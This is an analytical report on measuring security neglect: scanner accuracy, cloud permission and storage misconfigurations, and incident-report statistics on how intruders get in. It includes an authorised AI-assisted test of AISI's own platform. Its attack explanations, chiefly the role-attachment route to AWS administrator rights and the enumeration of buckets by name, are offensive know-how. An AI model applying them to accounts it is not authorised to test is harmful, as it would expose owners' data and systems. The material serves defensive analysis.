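Qualys and Tenable can count unpatched machines only on their customers' networks. Other organisations scan the whole internet from outside companies' networks without asking permission, so their counts include companies that have never bought a security product. But they can count only the machines that respond to their scans, which are a tiny share of the machines at a company like Tarn.

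### Exposure and vulnerability

A service is exposed if it answers a connection from any stranger on the internet. Tarn's online shop has to be exposed so that customers can use it. Being exposed is different from being vulnerable. Tarn's remote-access gateway is exposed but may be fully patched, while the test-bench computer has many vulnerabilities but strangers can't connect to it.

Some services are unsafe to expose even if their software has no known flaw. Hospitals exchange X-rays and scans through DICOM, a protocol from 1993 in which sign-in is optional. That may be tolerable inside a hospital, but on the internet it lets anyone connect. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) found 3,979 exposed DICOM services that used no encryption and accepted connections without a sign-in. Only 1,551 of them had a known software flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely.

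*Collaborative Response to Emerging Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Exposed Edge Devices* (Kijewski, 2025) divides exposed devices into nested groups that get smaller and harder to count. The largest group is all exposed devices, followed by those whose software version a scanner can read, those that are potentially vulnerable, and those that attackers have already broken into. Kijewski works for the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet every day.

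In August 2026, far more Zimbra mail servers were unpatched than were known to be compromised. *Unpatched Zimbra servers are falling to CVE-2026-73570 attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that at least 8,200 servers lacked the update for a flaw that attackers were using. Attackers could exploit the flaw only where an administrator had installed an optional package and turned on its notifications, so an unknown number of the 8,200 were safe from it. Shadowserver found 155 compromised servers on 20 August and 274 four days later. A headline about "Zimbra servers at risk" could therefore use either the unpatched count or the compromised count, which differed by a factor of about thirty.

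### How a scan works

Shodan, which launched in 2009, was the first well-known search engine for internet-connected devices. Censys followed in 2015 as a university project and is now a company. The paper *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Censys scanner works.

Censys starts by requesting a connection to every address in IPv4, the internet's older and more common numbering system. Each address has about 65,000 ports, which are numbered channels for different services. Censys tries about 200 common ports every day and takes about nine months to get through all 65,000. It also uses statistical models to predict where other services are.

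If something answers, the scanner works out what kind of service it is by listening for a greeting, trying the protocol that normally uses that port, and then trying other common protocols. The port number alone is a poor guide, because fewer than 3% of web services use port 80, the standard port for websites.

The scanner then tries to identify the product and version. Many programs send both in a short text called a banner. Censys also compares replies with about 10,000 fingerprints, such as the title of a device's sign-in page. When a manufacturer hides the version, Shadowserver sometimes compares the date a file on the device last changed with the date of the patch.

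Finally, Censys looks up the address in public registration records to find its owner and location. It rechecks each service at least daily and deletes any that has not responded for 72 hours. In a test with 100 new decoy servers, Censys took a median of 5.7 hours to find them, and Shodan took 60.9 hours. If Tarn's contractor accidentally opened a database to the internet one morning, the database could appear in Censys the same day.

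The Shadowserver Foundation sends about 310 billion packets a day. It writes special tests for the most serious new flaws and gives the results free to network owners and national response teams. Kijewski says that its scans do not sign in to systems or exploit flaws, which limits what they can show.

Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys sees 98% of IPv4 services on the ten most popular ports but only 62% across all ports. They also checked how many of the services listed by five search engines were still online:

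| Search engine | Services reported | Estimated live and distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 730 million |
| Shodan | 810 million | 550 million |
| Fofa | 3.1 billion | 403 million |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 346 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 270 million |

In a comparison run by Censys's own staff, the search engine that listed the most services had one of the lowest numbers of live ones, because it keeps old results. The comparison favours Censys, which deletes old records quickly, but it still shows that a search engine's raw count can be ten times too high.

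### Wrong products and wrong versions

Scanners can mistake one product for another. In August 2024, Shodan listed 216,000 devices running CODESYS, software for industrial controllers, but Durumeric and colleagues could confirm only about 2,600. Shodan searched one port for replies that contained the words "operating" and "system", and hundreds of thousands of ordinary web services matched.

Version errors are harder to spot. A scanner that reads an old version number in a banner can look up every CVE that affects that version and label the machine vulnerable. Shodan did this for 8,199 flaws and tested directly for only 38. In *Trust but Verify*, Huang, Griffioen and colleagues (2025) checked Shodan's labels with Nuclei, an open-source tool that sends harmless requests designed to reveal a particular flaw. For the 20 banner-based flaws they tested, over 95% of Shodan's labels were wrong.

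In a controlled test, Nuclei found only 79% of the vulnerable machines. Even if it missed the same share on the internet, no more than about 6% of Shodan's labels would have been right. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the 20 flaws aren't a representative sample of the 8,199, so the error rate for the rest could be quite different.

Nuclei confirmed most of the labels that Shodan had based on direct tests, but it also found many more vulnerable machines that Shodan had missed.

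One cause of false alarms is backporting, in which a supplier adds a security fix to an old version of its software without changing the version number. A scanner checking a Linux web server, for example, would read the old number and report a flaw that the supplier had already fixed. Owners can also block an attack without patching, and scans often can't detect that either.

PHP2Shell is a group of flaws in PHP, the language that many websites run on. In October 2026, nearly a week after the fix, Censys counted 32.4 million PHP services with a vulnerable version number and another 58.4 million that hid their version, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The number of vulnerable services could be as high as 90.8 million if all the hidden ones were vulnerable, or well below 32.4 million if the hidden ones were safe and suppliers had backported the fix to many of the visible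 ones.

Academic studies also infer flaws from software versions. *Expanding Access, Exposing Risk* (2026) matched Censys data on about 33,000 devices behind Starlink's satellite connections to the version ranges in a list of CVEs, so its results depend on the same guesswork.

### Decoys, changing addresses and missing owners

Some of the machines that scanners find are honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract and study attackers. Yaben and colleagues removed honeypots and other false signals from their DICOM scan, which cut the apparent number of exposed services by 39%, to 3,979. That implies an unfiltered count of about 6,500. Decoys were rarer among Siemens industrial controllers. *Time-to-Lie* (2024) judged 2,811 of 3,176 apparent controllers to be real.

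Filtering decoys (honeypots) out of scan results can also remove real machines. Censys dropped about 850,000 PHP services as suspected honeypots because they reported version numbers that had never existed, but a real server would look the same if its administrator had set a fake version number to confuse attackers.

The number of addresses found in a scan is a poor estimate of the number of machines. A controller on a mobile network may get a new address every few days, so a count over a month could include it several times. A company can also put hundreds of machines behind one address, and Censys doesn't try to reach those machines.

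Registration records for an internet address often don't identify the organization running the system there. Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that Censys found about 70% of exposed industrial control hosts on consumer and mobile networks. The records for those addresses name the phone company, not the factory or waterworks. Similarly, the records for Tarn's online shop would name the cloud provider.

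Finding the owner of an exposed system can be difficult. In October 2024, Censys found that the water systems of 268 American towns and cities had control screens anybody could operate without signing in. The US Environmental Protection Agency helped get more than 97% of them off the internet, but officials sometimes had to travel to a site to find the right person.

### Counts over time

Repeated scans avoid some of these problems, since an error that stays constant doesn't affect the trend. The BSI, Germany's federal cyber security agency, has published figures since at least 2024 on Microsoft Exchange, an email server that many organisations run themselves. In March 2024, about 45,000 Exchange servers in Germany were open to the internet (Security Affairs), and about 12% of them ran the 2010 or 2013 version, which Microsoft no longer supported (BSI, 2024). Six months later the share was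 below 10% (heise online, *CERT-Bund warns*).

On 14 October 2025, Microsoft ended ordinary support for Exchange Server 2016 and 2019. Cyber Security News' *Germany Exchange Servers Out-of-Support* reported that over 45% of the German servers ran the 2019 version and about 40% the 2016 one. The unsupported share therefore jumped to at least 85%, mainly because support had ended for these two versions. The BSI (2025) warned that the affected organisations included hospitals, schools, law firms and local councils.

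Those servers were in a worse position when new flaws appeared, although they were no easier to attack on 15 October than on the 13th. Microsoft fixed a critical flaw on 11 August 2026, but only customers enrolled in extended support could get the fix for the 2016 and 2019 versions. According to Help Net Security's *Nearly 22,000 Microsoft Exchange servers remain exposed to critical security flaw (CVE-2026-62911)* (2026), the BSI estimated on 28 August that about 85% of Germany's Exchange servers were still vulnerable.

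The same article cites Shadowserver's count of 5,100 unpatched servers in Germany, which is hard to reconcile with the BSI's estimate of 85%. If both were right, Germany would have only 6,000 Exchange servers. Even if the 2024 total of 45,000 had fallen by half, 85% of the remainder would be about 19,000 unpatched servers. The two organisations probably used different tests, or Shadowserver counted only the servers whose status it could confirm. The BSI's percentage seems more useful for judging how neglected German mail servers are, and Shadowserver's count may be closer to a minimum.

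Some counts of unpatched systems fall quickly. On 8 May 2026, the day after Ivanti announced a flaw in the servers companies use to manage staff phones, Shadowserver found 562 unpatched servers. It found 362 the following week, according to Security.NL's *Honderden Ivanti-servers missen patch voor actief aangevallen beveiligingslek* (2026). Owners may have patched the other 200, disconnected them or blocked the scanner.

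Attackers can also make the number of detected systems fall. In October 2023, intruders planted a hidden program on many Cisco network devices, and Shadowserver began counting the devices that responded to a test for it. The intruders changed the program twice within three weeks, and devices that nobody had cleaned disappeared from the count. Kijewski's timeline shows that Shadowserver had to revise its test each time, and that detections rose again after the second revision.

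Censys tracked four business products, including Microsoft's SharePoint Server, from January 2024 to May 2026. The share of servers on the oldest versions of each product changed by about one percentage point or less, probably because their owners had abandoned them. Yaben and colleagues saw no sign of maintenance on about half of the exposed DICOM services over five months.

New software adds to the problem much faster. The number of addresses with exposed AI-related software rose from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. The largest group ran n8n, a tool that connects AI agents to other services and stores passwords for them. Among the n8n servers whose version was visible, 76% had a version number linked to at least one critical flaw. Some of these matches may be false alarms, as some of Shodan's were, but new software can clearly leave a company with an unsafe server on the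 internet too.

### A company with nothing to see

Suppose Tarn closes its online shop and replaces its remote-access gateway with a rented service. Staff sign in to that service, and a small program on Tarn's network connects out to it. Tarn's firewall now blocks every incoming connection. A scan of its addresses finds nothing, and a ranking of companies by exposure would put Tarn among the safest.

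The internal network has not changed. The rented service requires only a password, so the intruder who phished the clerk can sign in as her and follow the same attack path as before. CISA's team similarly took over the large healthcare organisation's domain from inside after the team's external test had failed.

A web-hosting company may have 5,000 exposed servers and a small, well-kept office network. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) compared 87,865 websites that had not yet installed the PHP2Shell fix. Two days after the fix was released, 96% of the sites on five managed hosting networks had a fixed version, compared with 13% of those on cloud servers that customers update themselves. Prompt patching of a site on managed hosting is therefore evidence about the hosting company's staff, not the site owner's.

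An exposed Exchange server is better evidence about the internal network, because it runs on Active Directory and usually has the same administrators as the rest of the network. If they have left it unsupported and open to the internet, they may well have neglected internal machines too. But this applies only to organisations that still run their own mail server. Tarn no longer does, having moved its email to the cloud without improving its Active Directory.

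Scan counts also don't show what share of companies is affected. If 100 of 1,000 companies each run one exposed mail server, and 85 of those servers are vulnerable, a scan would correctly report that 85% of exposed mail servers are vulnerable, but only 8.5% of the companies would have a vulnerable one. The scan also wouldn't cover the companies' internal networks. To estimate prevalence, a researcher would have to match each address to a company and include the companies with no exposed machines, which registration records rarely allow.

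We can't safely infer from internet-wide scans whether companies' internal systems are in better or worse condition than the exposed ones. Companies tend to patch internet-facing systems first, so their internal servers could be in worse condition. But scans also pick up many abandoned machines, which are probably in worse condition than the servers a company uses every day. A scanner run inside a company's network, with its permission, could settle the question for that company because it can try risky tests and sign in to machines.

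## Cloud identity and storage misconfigurations

An internet scan can find Tarn's online shop but can't read the settings of the cloud account that runs it. Those settings determine who can read the customer database, start new servers or delete everything. Most figures about cloud settings come from companies that sell monitoring or security products and read their customers' accounts with permission.

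### Users, roles, keys and policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the most widely used cloud provider, calls its permission system Identity and Access Management (IAM). IAM checks every request against the customer's configuration of users, groups, roles and services (Hu and Khurshid, 2023, *TAC*). Users and groups work much as they do in Active Directory. A role is a set of permissions that a user or machine takes on when needed, usually with temporary credentials.

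A policy grants the permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) lists four parts of a policy statement: who is asking, which actions it covers, which resources they apply to, and whether to allow or deny them. For example, a policy might allow the shop's web server to read the folder of product photos. An asterisk stands for everything. After the name of S3, Amazon's storage service, it allows all 106 S3 actions, and on its own it allows every action in every AWS service.

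Programs outside the cloud often sign in with an access key, a long random string that works like a password. In *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, Tafani-Dereeper of Datadog, which sells monitoring software, calls a credential long-lived if it never changes or expires. Tarn's contractor copied such a key to his laptop to install updates to the shop. He finished the job three years ago, and the key still works.

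Excessive permissions and old keys are the typical flaws of a cloud account because the provider patches its own services, while the customer has to decide who can use them. A firewall around Tarn's office doesn't stop someone with a stolen key. The key works from anywhere because providers leave their control interfaces open to the internet by design (Datadog, *State of Cloud Security*, 2026).

Customers have to patch the programs they run on rented servers, and many intrusions start in those programs. Datadog cites a Google Cloud estimate that 44.5% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 began with a software vulnerability. In Datadog's own data, the median number of serious open flaws per cloud service rose from 4 in February 2026 to 16 in November, which Datadog attributes to AI models finding more flaws.

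Permissions determine how much an intruder can do after breaking in. Hu and Khurshid explain that in the 2019 breach of the American bank Capital One, the attacker controlled a rented machine whose role could take on a second role with permission to read the bank's storage. The breach exposed more than 100 million customer records.

### Two permissions that give full control

Suppose the contractor's key belongs to a user called "deploy", whose only permissions are to start virtual machines and to attach an existing role to a machine it starts. The account also contains a role called "setup" with full administrator rights, which the contractor used once to build the shop.

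| What "deploy" may do | What an intruder with its key gets |
|---|---|
| Start machines | A machine with no rights in the account |
| Attach roles | Nothing, without a machine to attach one to |
| Both | A machine with administrator rights |

An intruder who finds the key starts a machine, attaches the "setup" role to it and signs in. From the machine, the intruder requests temporary credentials for that role and becomes an administrator of the whole account. No software has malfunctioned, and a reviewer who looked separately at the permissions to start machines and attach the role might approve both.

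What matters is therefore the total that a user can reach:

*effective permissions = permissions granted directly + permissions of every identity the user can take over*

Real accounts can contain this combination even if nobody wrote it. Tafani-Dereeper gives the example of AWS's ready-made policy AWSMarketplaceFullAccess. Its name suggests it only lets people buy software, but it also lets an attacker start a machine with a privileged role. Tarn could close the path by allowing "deploy" to attach only one role, with few rights.

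Hu and Khurshid reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and found five ways to gain permissions: requesting them, having another service grant them, joining a group, running code as another identity, and creating or resetting another identity's credentials. They turned these into 219 templates, while Pacu, a widely known attack tool, includes 21 patterns. They use the comparison to promote their own detector, but the difference suggests that an account can pass an automated check and still have a path to administrator access.

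Two permissions can also together expose data without making anyone an administrator. CloudLens, a program that maps attack paths, found such a case in a commercial cloud account (*CloudLens*, 2024). One user could access both a store of sensitive data and a public one. An attacker who took over that user could quickly copy gigabytes from the sensitive store to the public one and download them.

### How much access is excessive

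Yeboah-Duako and Datta compared the permissions of 789 open-source AWS applications with what their code needed. About 47.7% had more permissions than they needed, and 18.8% had unnecessary permissions that an attacker could use to gain more. In one task-management application, all five functions could read, change and delete records, although each needed only one of its six permissions.

The applications had an average of 418.75 permissions and needed an average of 1.55. The first figure probably overstates how many permissions a typical application has. If an asterisk alone counts as 14,000 permissions, the average could reach about 420 with only 3% of applications using one and the rest having almost none. The sample also came from public code on GitHub, so it doesn't show how often companies grant excess permissions in their own accounts.

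Vendors' figures do come from company accounts. In 2023, Datadog found that 23% of its customers' AWS virtual machines and 37% of their Google Cloud ones had sensitive permissions. In its 2024 study, the shares were about 18% and 33%. Tenable measured the share of organisations with at least one machine that was open to the internet, had a critical software flaw and held powerful permissions. According to Cybersecurity Dive, that share fell from 38% in the first half of 2024 to 29% between October 2024 and March 2025.

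Datadog reports that 14% of organisations in its 2026 study ran machines in the AWS account that manages all their other accounts, up from 9% a year earlier. An intruder who takes over one of those machines could gain control of the organisation's entire cloud.

### Old keys and missing second factors

The 2026 study covers thousands of Datadog's customers and mostly uses data from September 2026. For accounts with an active key, the table shows the share with a key more than one year old and the share with a key more than three years old. Entra ID is Microsoft's cloud sign-in service.

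| Account type | Over 1 year, 2024 | Over 1 year, 2025 | Over 1 year, 2026 | Over 3 years, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS users | 60% | 59% | 57% | 30% |
| Google Cloud service accounts | 62% | 55% | 59% | 29% |
| Entra ID applications | 46% | 40% | 34% | 13% |

Datadog's 2024 and 2025 announcements give the earlier shares directly. The 2026 one-year shares are calculated by subtracting the accounts with newer keys from the total. At AWS, the share of keys over a year old has barely changed, but the share over three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30%. Companies are apparently replacing some of their newer keys and leaving the oldest in place, as Tarn did with its backup password.

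The longer a key exists, the more chances it has to end up in a script, a backup or a web page, even if it has few rights or the program that used it is gone. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports finding 1,748 verified credentials on 9,804 websites. AWS keys made up more than 16% of the credentials and appeared on 4,693 sites. Many sites load the same outside code, so one careless supplier can expose a key on all of them.

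New services create long-lived keys too. The service for running AI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, generates them by default, and Datadog found that 97% of organisations using Azure left that setting unchanged.

Datadog's 2023 *State of Cloud Security* reports that 31% of AWS users with console access didn't have to use a second factor in October 2023. These users were spread across two in five organisations. The 2026 edition has no equivalent figure, but it reports that 37% of organisations still had staff signing in as AWS users instead of only through a central company login, down from 45% in 2024. Such users are easy to forget. If Tarn disables a departing employee's directory account, a separate AWS user in his name keeps working.

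### How storage becomes public

Cloud storage keeps files in containers called buckets. New S3 buckets have always been private, but an owner can open one to outsiders by editing its access list or attaching a policy. Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018) explain in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* that an access list can admit everyone, or only "authenticated users". The second option admits anyone with an AWS account, though its name suggests only a company's own staff. Censys' *It's Raining Buckets* notes that a free account is enough.

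Outsiders find buckets by guessing their names, which form part of a web address. Amazon's servers return one error message if a bucket doesn't exist and another if it exists but is private. If the bucket is public, they return a list of its files.

By June 2018, Continella and colleagues had found 240,461 S3 buckets by guessing names, searching popular websites and using DNS lookup records. Anyone could list the files in 11.01% of the buckets, read them in 8.46% and write to 2.29%. Some owners meant their buckets to be public, for example to host a website's images, but public write access is harder to justify. In February 2018, attackers used a writable bucket to add cryptocurrency-mining code to a *Los Angeles Times* website.

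Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) argued in *Stratosphere* that earlier scans missed the worst buckets because they looked for easily guessed names. They rebuilt the name-guessing part of the 2018 study and found that over 99% of the valid names it guessed had three or four characters, while 98% of the names in real internet traffic were longer. Rebuilding only that part was a little unfair to the 2018 study, which also had other sources of names. Cable and Gregory's team wrote a program that learned naming patterns from real examples, much as password crackers do.

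A study of 2.1 million storage buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba found that about 10.6% of the public ones contained files that seemed sensitive, such as database copies and cryptographic keys. That is 5.3 times the share found in earlier work. The estimate is based on file names, not contents, so some of the files may have been harmless.

On AWS, buckets created or updated in the past year were more likely to have dangerous permissions than older ones. Cable and colleagues blamed AWS's complicated system of more than 100 possible permissions. Alibaba's system has only three settings, yet anyone could write to 70 of the 123 public buckets there whose permissions the researchers could read. The sample is very small, but it suggests that a simple permission system doesn't prevent the mistake.

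They also set up 35 decoy buckets with each provider. Strangers began to probe them within a day, while AWS took four months to warn that the decoys it hosted were public. Other people had already left warning files in thousands of real buckets, and 46% of the owners kept uploading files without noticing the warnings.

### New defaults and old buckets

In 2018, AWS introduced a setting that blocks public access whatever a bucket's other permissions allow. AWS announced in *Heads-Up* that from April 2023 all new buckets, however customers created them, would have this setting on and access lists off by default. To make a new bucket public, its owner now has to remove the block and then grant access, so a single mistake no longer exposes it.

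AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) said that existing buckets would not change, so a bucket opened by accident in 2019 could still be public. According to Tafani-Dereeper, Azure also blocks public access by default for storage accounts created after November 2023, while Google Cloud lets customers turn on a similar block.

Datadog's *State of AWS Security* reported in 2022 that 36% of organisations using S3 had at least one public bucket, but that only 2% of all buckets were public. If each bucket independently had a 2% chance of being public, a company with 22 buckets would have a 36% chance of having at least one public bucket.

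The share of public buckets hardly changed after the defaults changed. The 2024 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* put it at 1.48%, compared with 1.5% a year earlier, although the share of buckets covered by a public access block rose from 73% to 79%. The 2018 figure of 11% isn't comparable with these because outside researchers find only buckets whose names they can guess or see in use, while Datadog counts all of its customers' buckets.

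In scans from October 2024 to March 2025, Tenable found sensitive data in 9% of its customers' public cloud storage and classed 97% of that data as restricted or confidential, according to ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively*. The 9% is close to the 10.6% in the 2021 study, even though Tenable could look inside accounts and the earlier researchers could only read file names.

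Combining Datadog's 1.48% with Tenable's 9% gives a rough estimate that one bucket in 750 is both public and sensitive. At that rate, about one in eight companies with 100 buckets would have at least one such bucket. Public exposure of sensitive data may be more common in databases. The *2025 State of Cloud Security Report* (2025) from Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, found that 38% of organisations with sensitive data in their databases had exposed those databases to the public.

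### AISI's search of its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of AISI's research platform, which runs on AWS. The copy was separate from the live platform and held no real data, but had the same defences. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine and tried to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. An AI model found a five-step attack path for less than £150.

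The staff used several recent models to test the platform. A coding agent reviewed its source code, a model attacked the staging copy on its own, and a security researcher directed a model and approved each action. Both kinds of live attack exposed the five-step path, which came from a mistake in how the platform isolated its users. The models also found access-control errors, other ways to gain greater privileges, and weaknesses in the software supply chain. AISI fixed the serious flaws.

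The code review produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", and also the most false alarms. An experienced engineer found that many of the reported problems were minor or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate compromises, and others were already guarded against elsewhere in the code. The review was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time, because only people who knew the platform well could sort the reports. AISI doesn't publish the number of reports, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate.

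A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other identities' credentials.

AISI has its own security staff and tests AI models' hacking skills, so its platform is probably better run than most companies' cloud accounts, but it still had a path from an ordinary user to other people's data. One example isn't enough to tell how common such paths are, and a research platform has to let its users run their own programs, which makes isolation harder than in Tarn's shop. The exercise may also have missed some flaws in the live platform, because a copy built from the same code repeats its design mistakes but may lack an old key that somebody created by hand.

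### Cloud identity in tests of AI attackers

AISI notes that chaining several techniques, as the model did on its platform, takes skills similar to those its cyber ranges assess. However, published tests of AI attackers focus on machines, company networks and websites. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) finds that most specialised AI attackers work in these areas and that each other area has only one dedicated system.

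An exercise can use rented machines without testing cloud identity. The survey includes an older program, not based on a language model, that rediscovered 16 known ways to gain more operating system privileges on machines rented from Amazon and DigitalOcean. An attacker could fully control the operating system of Tarn's rented web server and still be unable to read any bucket if the server's role doesn't allow it.

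Some benchmarks leave out permission flaws because of how their designers choose targets. *PACEbench* (2025) builds its four scenarios around flaws with CVE numbers, which a customer's badly written policy wouldn't normally have. *AgentCyberRange* gives the attacker the web addresses of its targets and tools for exploiting websites and moving through internal networks. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) similarly describes its range exercises in terms of scanning, exploitation and movement between connected systems.

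Researchers have built collections of cloud permission flaws to test programs that detect them. Hu and Khurshid found only one public collection, with 31 simple tasks, and created another with 2,500 tasks, which average 1,282 permissions and 137 entities such as users and roles. A detector can analyse such a configuration as a file, whereas an attacker in a live account often has to discover its permissions by trying them, which may set off an alarm.

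Cloud accounts are also harder to reproduce in a range than Windows networks. A builder can install Active Directory on a few virtual machines, but only Amazon runs AWS's permission system. To recreate Tarn's shop, the builder would have to open a real AWS account, as AISI did for its staging copy, or use software that imitates AWS. That software would have to apply AWS's rules for attaching roles accurately, or the "deploy" key might not lead to "setup" as it does at Tarn.

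## How intruders first get in

AISI's cloud exercise, like its cyber ranges, started the attacker on the inside, but real intruders have to get in first. Several companies that investigate intrusions publish yearly figures on how intruders do this, and the figures differ, most of all for stolen passwords.

### First steps and later ones

An initial access vector is the way an intruder first gets into a network. At Tarn it was the fake sign-in page that captured the clerk's password. The backup password in the old script mattered just as much to the takeover of the domain, but it wasn't an initial access vector because the intruder could read the script only after getting in. Requiring a second factor at the gateway might have kept this intruder out, but a later one could still have used the password in the script.

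Counting only the first step of a breach gives a much lower figure for credential abuse than counting every step. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, credential abuse was the first step in 13% of breaches but appeared at some point in 39%. In about 26% of breaches, intruders got in some other way and used credentials later. A separate ranking in the report lists the use of stolen credentials at 36%, possibly because that category leaves out guessed passwords.

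Intruders exploited a software flaw as their first step in 31% of breaches and at any point in 32%, so hardly any breaches began some other way and involved a software flaw only later. Each breach counts only once, however many flaws the intruder used, so these figures could miss further flaws exploited after entry. CISA's red teams seldom needed a software flaw after entry.

### Three reports compared

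Verizon combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and investigators. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers only investigations by Mandiant, a Google-owned security company. *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers cases that Sophos, which sells security products and monitoring, handled for its clients.

| | Verizon | Mandiant | Sophos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 20,000 breaches | Over 500,000 hours of investigations | 661 cases |
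| Period | November 2024 to October 2025 | January to December 2025 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
| What the shares describe | First known step | First known step | Why the entry worked |
| Cases left out | Staff errors and insider misuse | Entry unknown | Too unclear to classify |
| Software flaws | 31% | 32% | 16% |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| Password guessing | Not listed | Part of "other" | 16% |
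| Phishing by email | 16%, including texts | 6% | 6%, all phishing |
| Live deception, mostly by phone | 6% | 11% | Not listed |
| Foothold from another intruder | Not listed | 10% | Not listed |

The columns need not add up to 100% because each report also has categories not shown here. Mandiant's other categories include malicious or hacked websites (8%), insiders (6%) and break-ins through another company (5%).

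Verizon counts a case as a breach only if an unauthorised person definitely obtained data. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations, so most of its cases might not qualify as breaches under Verizon's definition. This makes the two reports' agreement on the share for software flaws, which is nearly identical in both, weaker confirmation than it seems.

Mandiant's shares also leave out cases in which investigators couldn't tell how the intruder got in, and those cases probably aren't typical. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes intrusions involving a hidden program called BRICKSTORM, which went undetected for 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so the record of the entry was usually gone by the time anyone looked. Intruders put BRICKSTORM on equipment such as remote-access gateways, which most security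 software can't monitor. If they often got in through flaws in that equipment, the true share of intrusions that began with a software flaw is higher than 32%.

How intruders get in also depends on the kind of system. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing was the most common method in Mandiant's cloud investigations, at 23%, while software flaws accounted for 6%. That 6% is hard to reconcile with Google Cloud's estimate of 44.5% for early 2026. The later estimate may include more break-ins to programs that customers run on rented servers, while Mandiant's cases involved many thefts from online business applications.

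### Why the reports disagree about credentials

If Verizon, Mandiant and Sophos had each investigated Tarn, Verizon would have recorded phishing as the first step and credential abuse as a later one. Mandiant would have recorded email phishing. Sophos separates how an intruder got in from why the attempt succeeded, which it calls the root cause. It would have listed the remote-access gateway as the way in, and phishing as the root cause if investigators could find the email.

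Sophos files a case under "compromised credentials" when it knows that an intruder had a working password but not where the password came from. Missing logs are common, and some firewalls keep theirs for only seven days, or even 24 hours. The 42% in the table therefore includes an unknown number of phishing cases, along with cases in which criminals had stolen the password long before and sold it.

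Sophos reports that 67% of its root causes were related to identity, which includes phishing, password guessing, stolen sign-in tokens and abused business relationships as well as the 42%. The nearest equivalent categories add up to 35% for Verizon (credentials, phishing and live deception) and 26% for Mandiant. Mandiant's total would be 39% even if its entire "other" category were password guessing, which it isn't. Different categories explain part of the disagreement, but a large gap remains.

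Much of the remaining difference between the reports probably comes from their clients. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees supplied 84% of Sophos's cases, and more than half of the cases came from organisations with 250 or fewer. The flaws that Mandiant saw most often were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, and a firm of 200 people is unlikely to run the first two. Verizon collected data in bulk on large extortion campaigns, and a campaign that uses one flaw against hundreds of companies adds hundreds of breaches to the total for software flaws.

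Sophos (2025) reported that in 56% of its 2024 cases, intruders used valid accounts to enter through remote services such as gateways and firewalls. This figure describes the way in, so it isn't an earlier value of the 67%, which describes root causes. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) states that identity weaknesses "played a material role" in almost 90% of investigations. This is compatible with Verizon's 13%, because an account with too many rights could play such a role long after the intruder had entered through a software flaw.

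### Which entries rest on neglect

An entry results from neglect if the company could have prevented it with a patch or setting that already existed. Some entries through software flaws meet this test and others don't, and two published figures seem to contradict each other about which is more common. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), puts the average time to exploitation at minus seven days, or a week before the patch came out. Sophos found a median of 322 days between a supplier's announcement or patch and the attack.

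Kutscher's figure appears to measure when attackers first used a flaw anywhere, while Sophos measured when they used it against a particular client, so both can be true of the same flaw. Suppose attackers break into three companies a week before a patch appears and into seven others about 300 days after it. The time to first exploitation is minus seven days, but the median victim had about 300 days to install the patch.

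Mandiant found signs that at least four groups used the SAP flaw before SAP released a patch in April 2025, and six more used it afterwards. At least two groups exploited the SharePoint flaw before the July patches, and three more did later. Victims could do little before the patches except keep the server off the internet, but many of the later ones could have patched. Mandiant's 32% figure doesn't separate these two cases.

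If Sophos calculated the 322-day median by case, it largely describes owners of SonicWall firewalls. Sophos could identify the exact flaw in only 52 cases, about half of those it attributed to software flaws, and 35 of the 52 involved a single SonicWall flaw. The other 17 cases are too few to pull the median outside the range of delays for that flaw.

Verizon has broader evidence that old flaws remain useful to attackers. Of the flaws on CISA's KEV list with recent signs of exploitation, nearly half showed attack activity almost every day. Four in five of the flaws attacked that often had received their CVE numbers before 2024. This activity includes failed attempts as well as break-ins, but criminals would have little reason to keep trying a flaw that everybody had patched.

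The share of breaches that Verizon traced to exploited software flaws rose from 20% to 31% in a year. Help Net Security's *Vulnerability exploitation is the dominant initial access vector* (2026) attributes the rise to slow patching and notes that the data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Slow patching is a plausible cause, since companies fully repaired a smaller share of KEV flaws in 2025 than in 2024. But it can't explain attacks that came before a patch was available, and the three flaws that Mandiant found were exploited most often all had such attacks.

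When intruders use stolen passwords, the usual neglect is a missing second factor. Sophos found that second factors were absent or not fully set up in 59% of its cases. Some clients thought they had turned them on, others had set them up wrongly, and others had knowingly gone without, sometimes because managers were "uncomfortable" with them. If the 59% and the 67% for identity cover the same 661 cases, both problems occurred together in at least 27% of them. Even in those cases, the missing or incomplete second factor may not have been on the account the intruder used.

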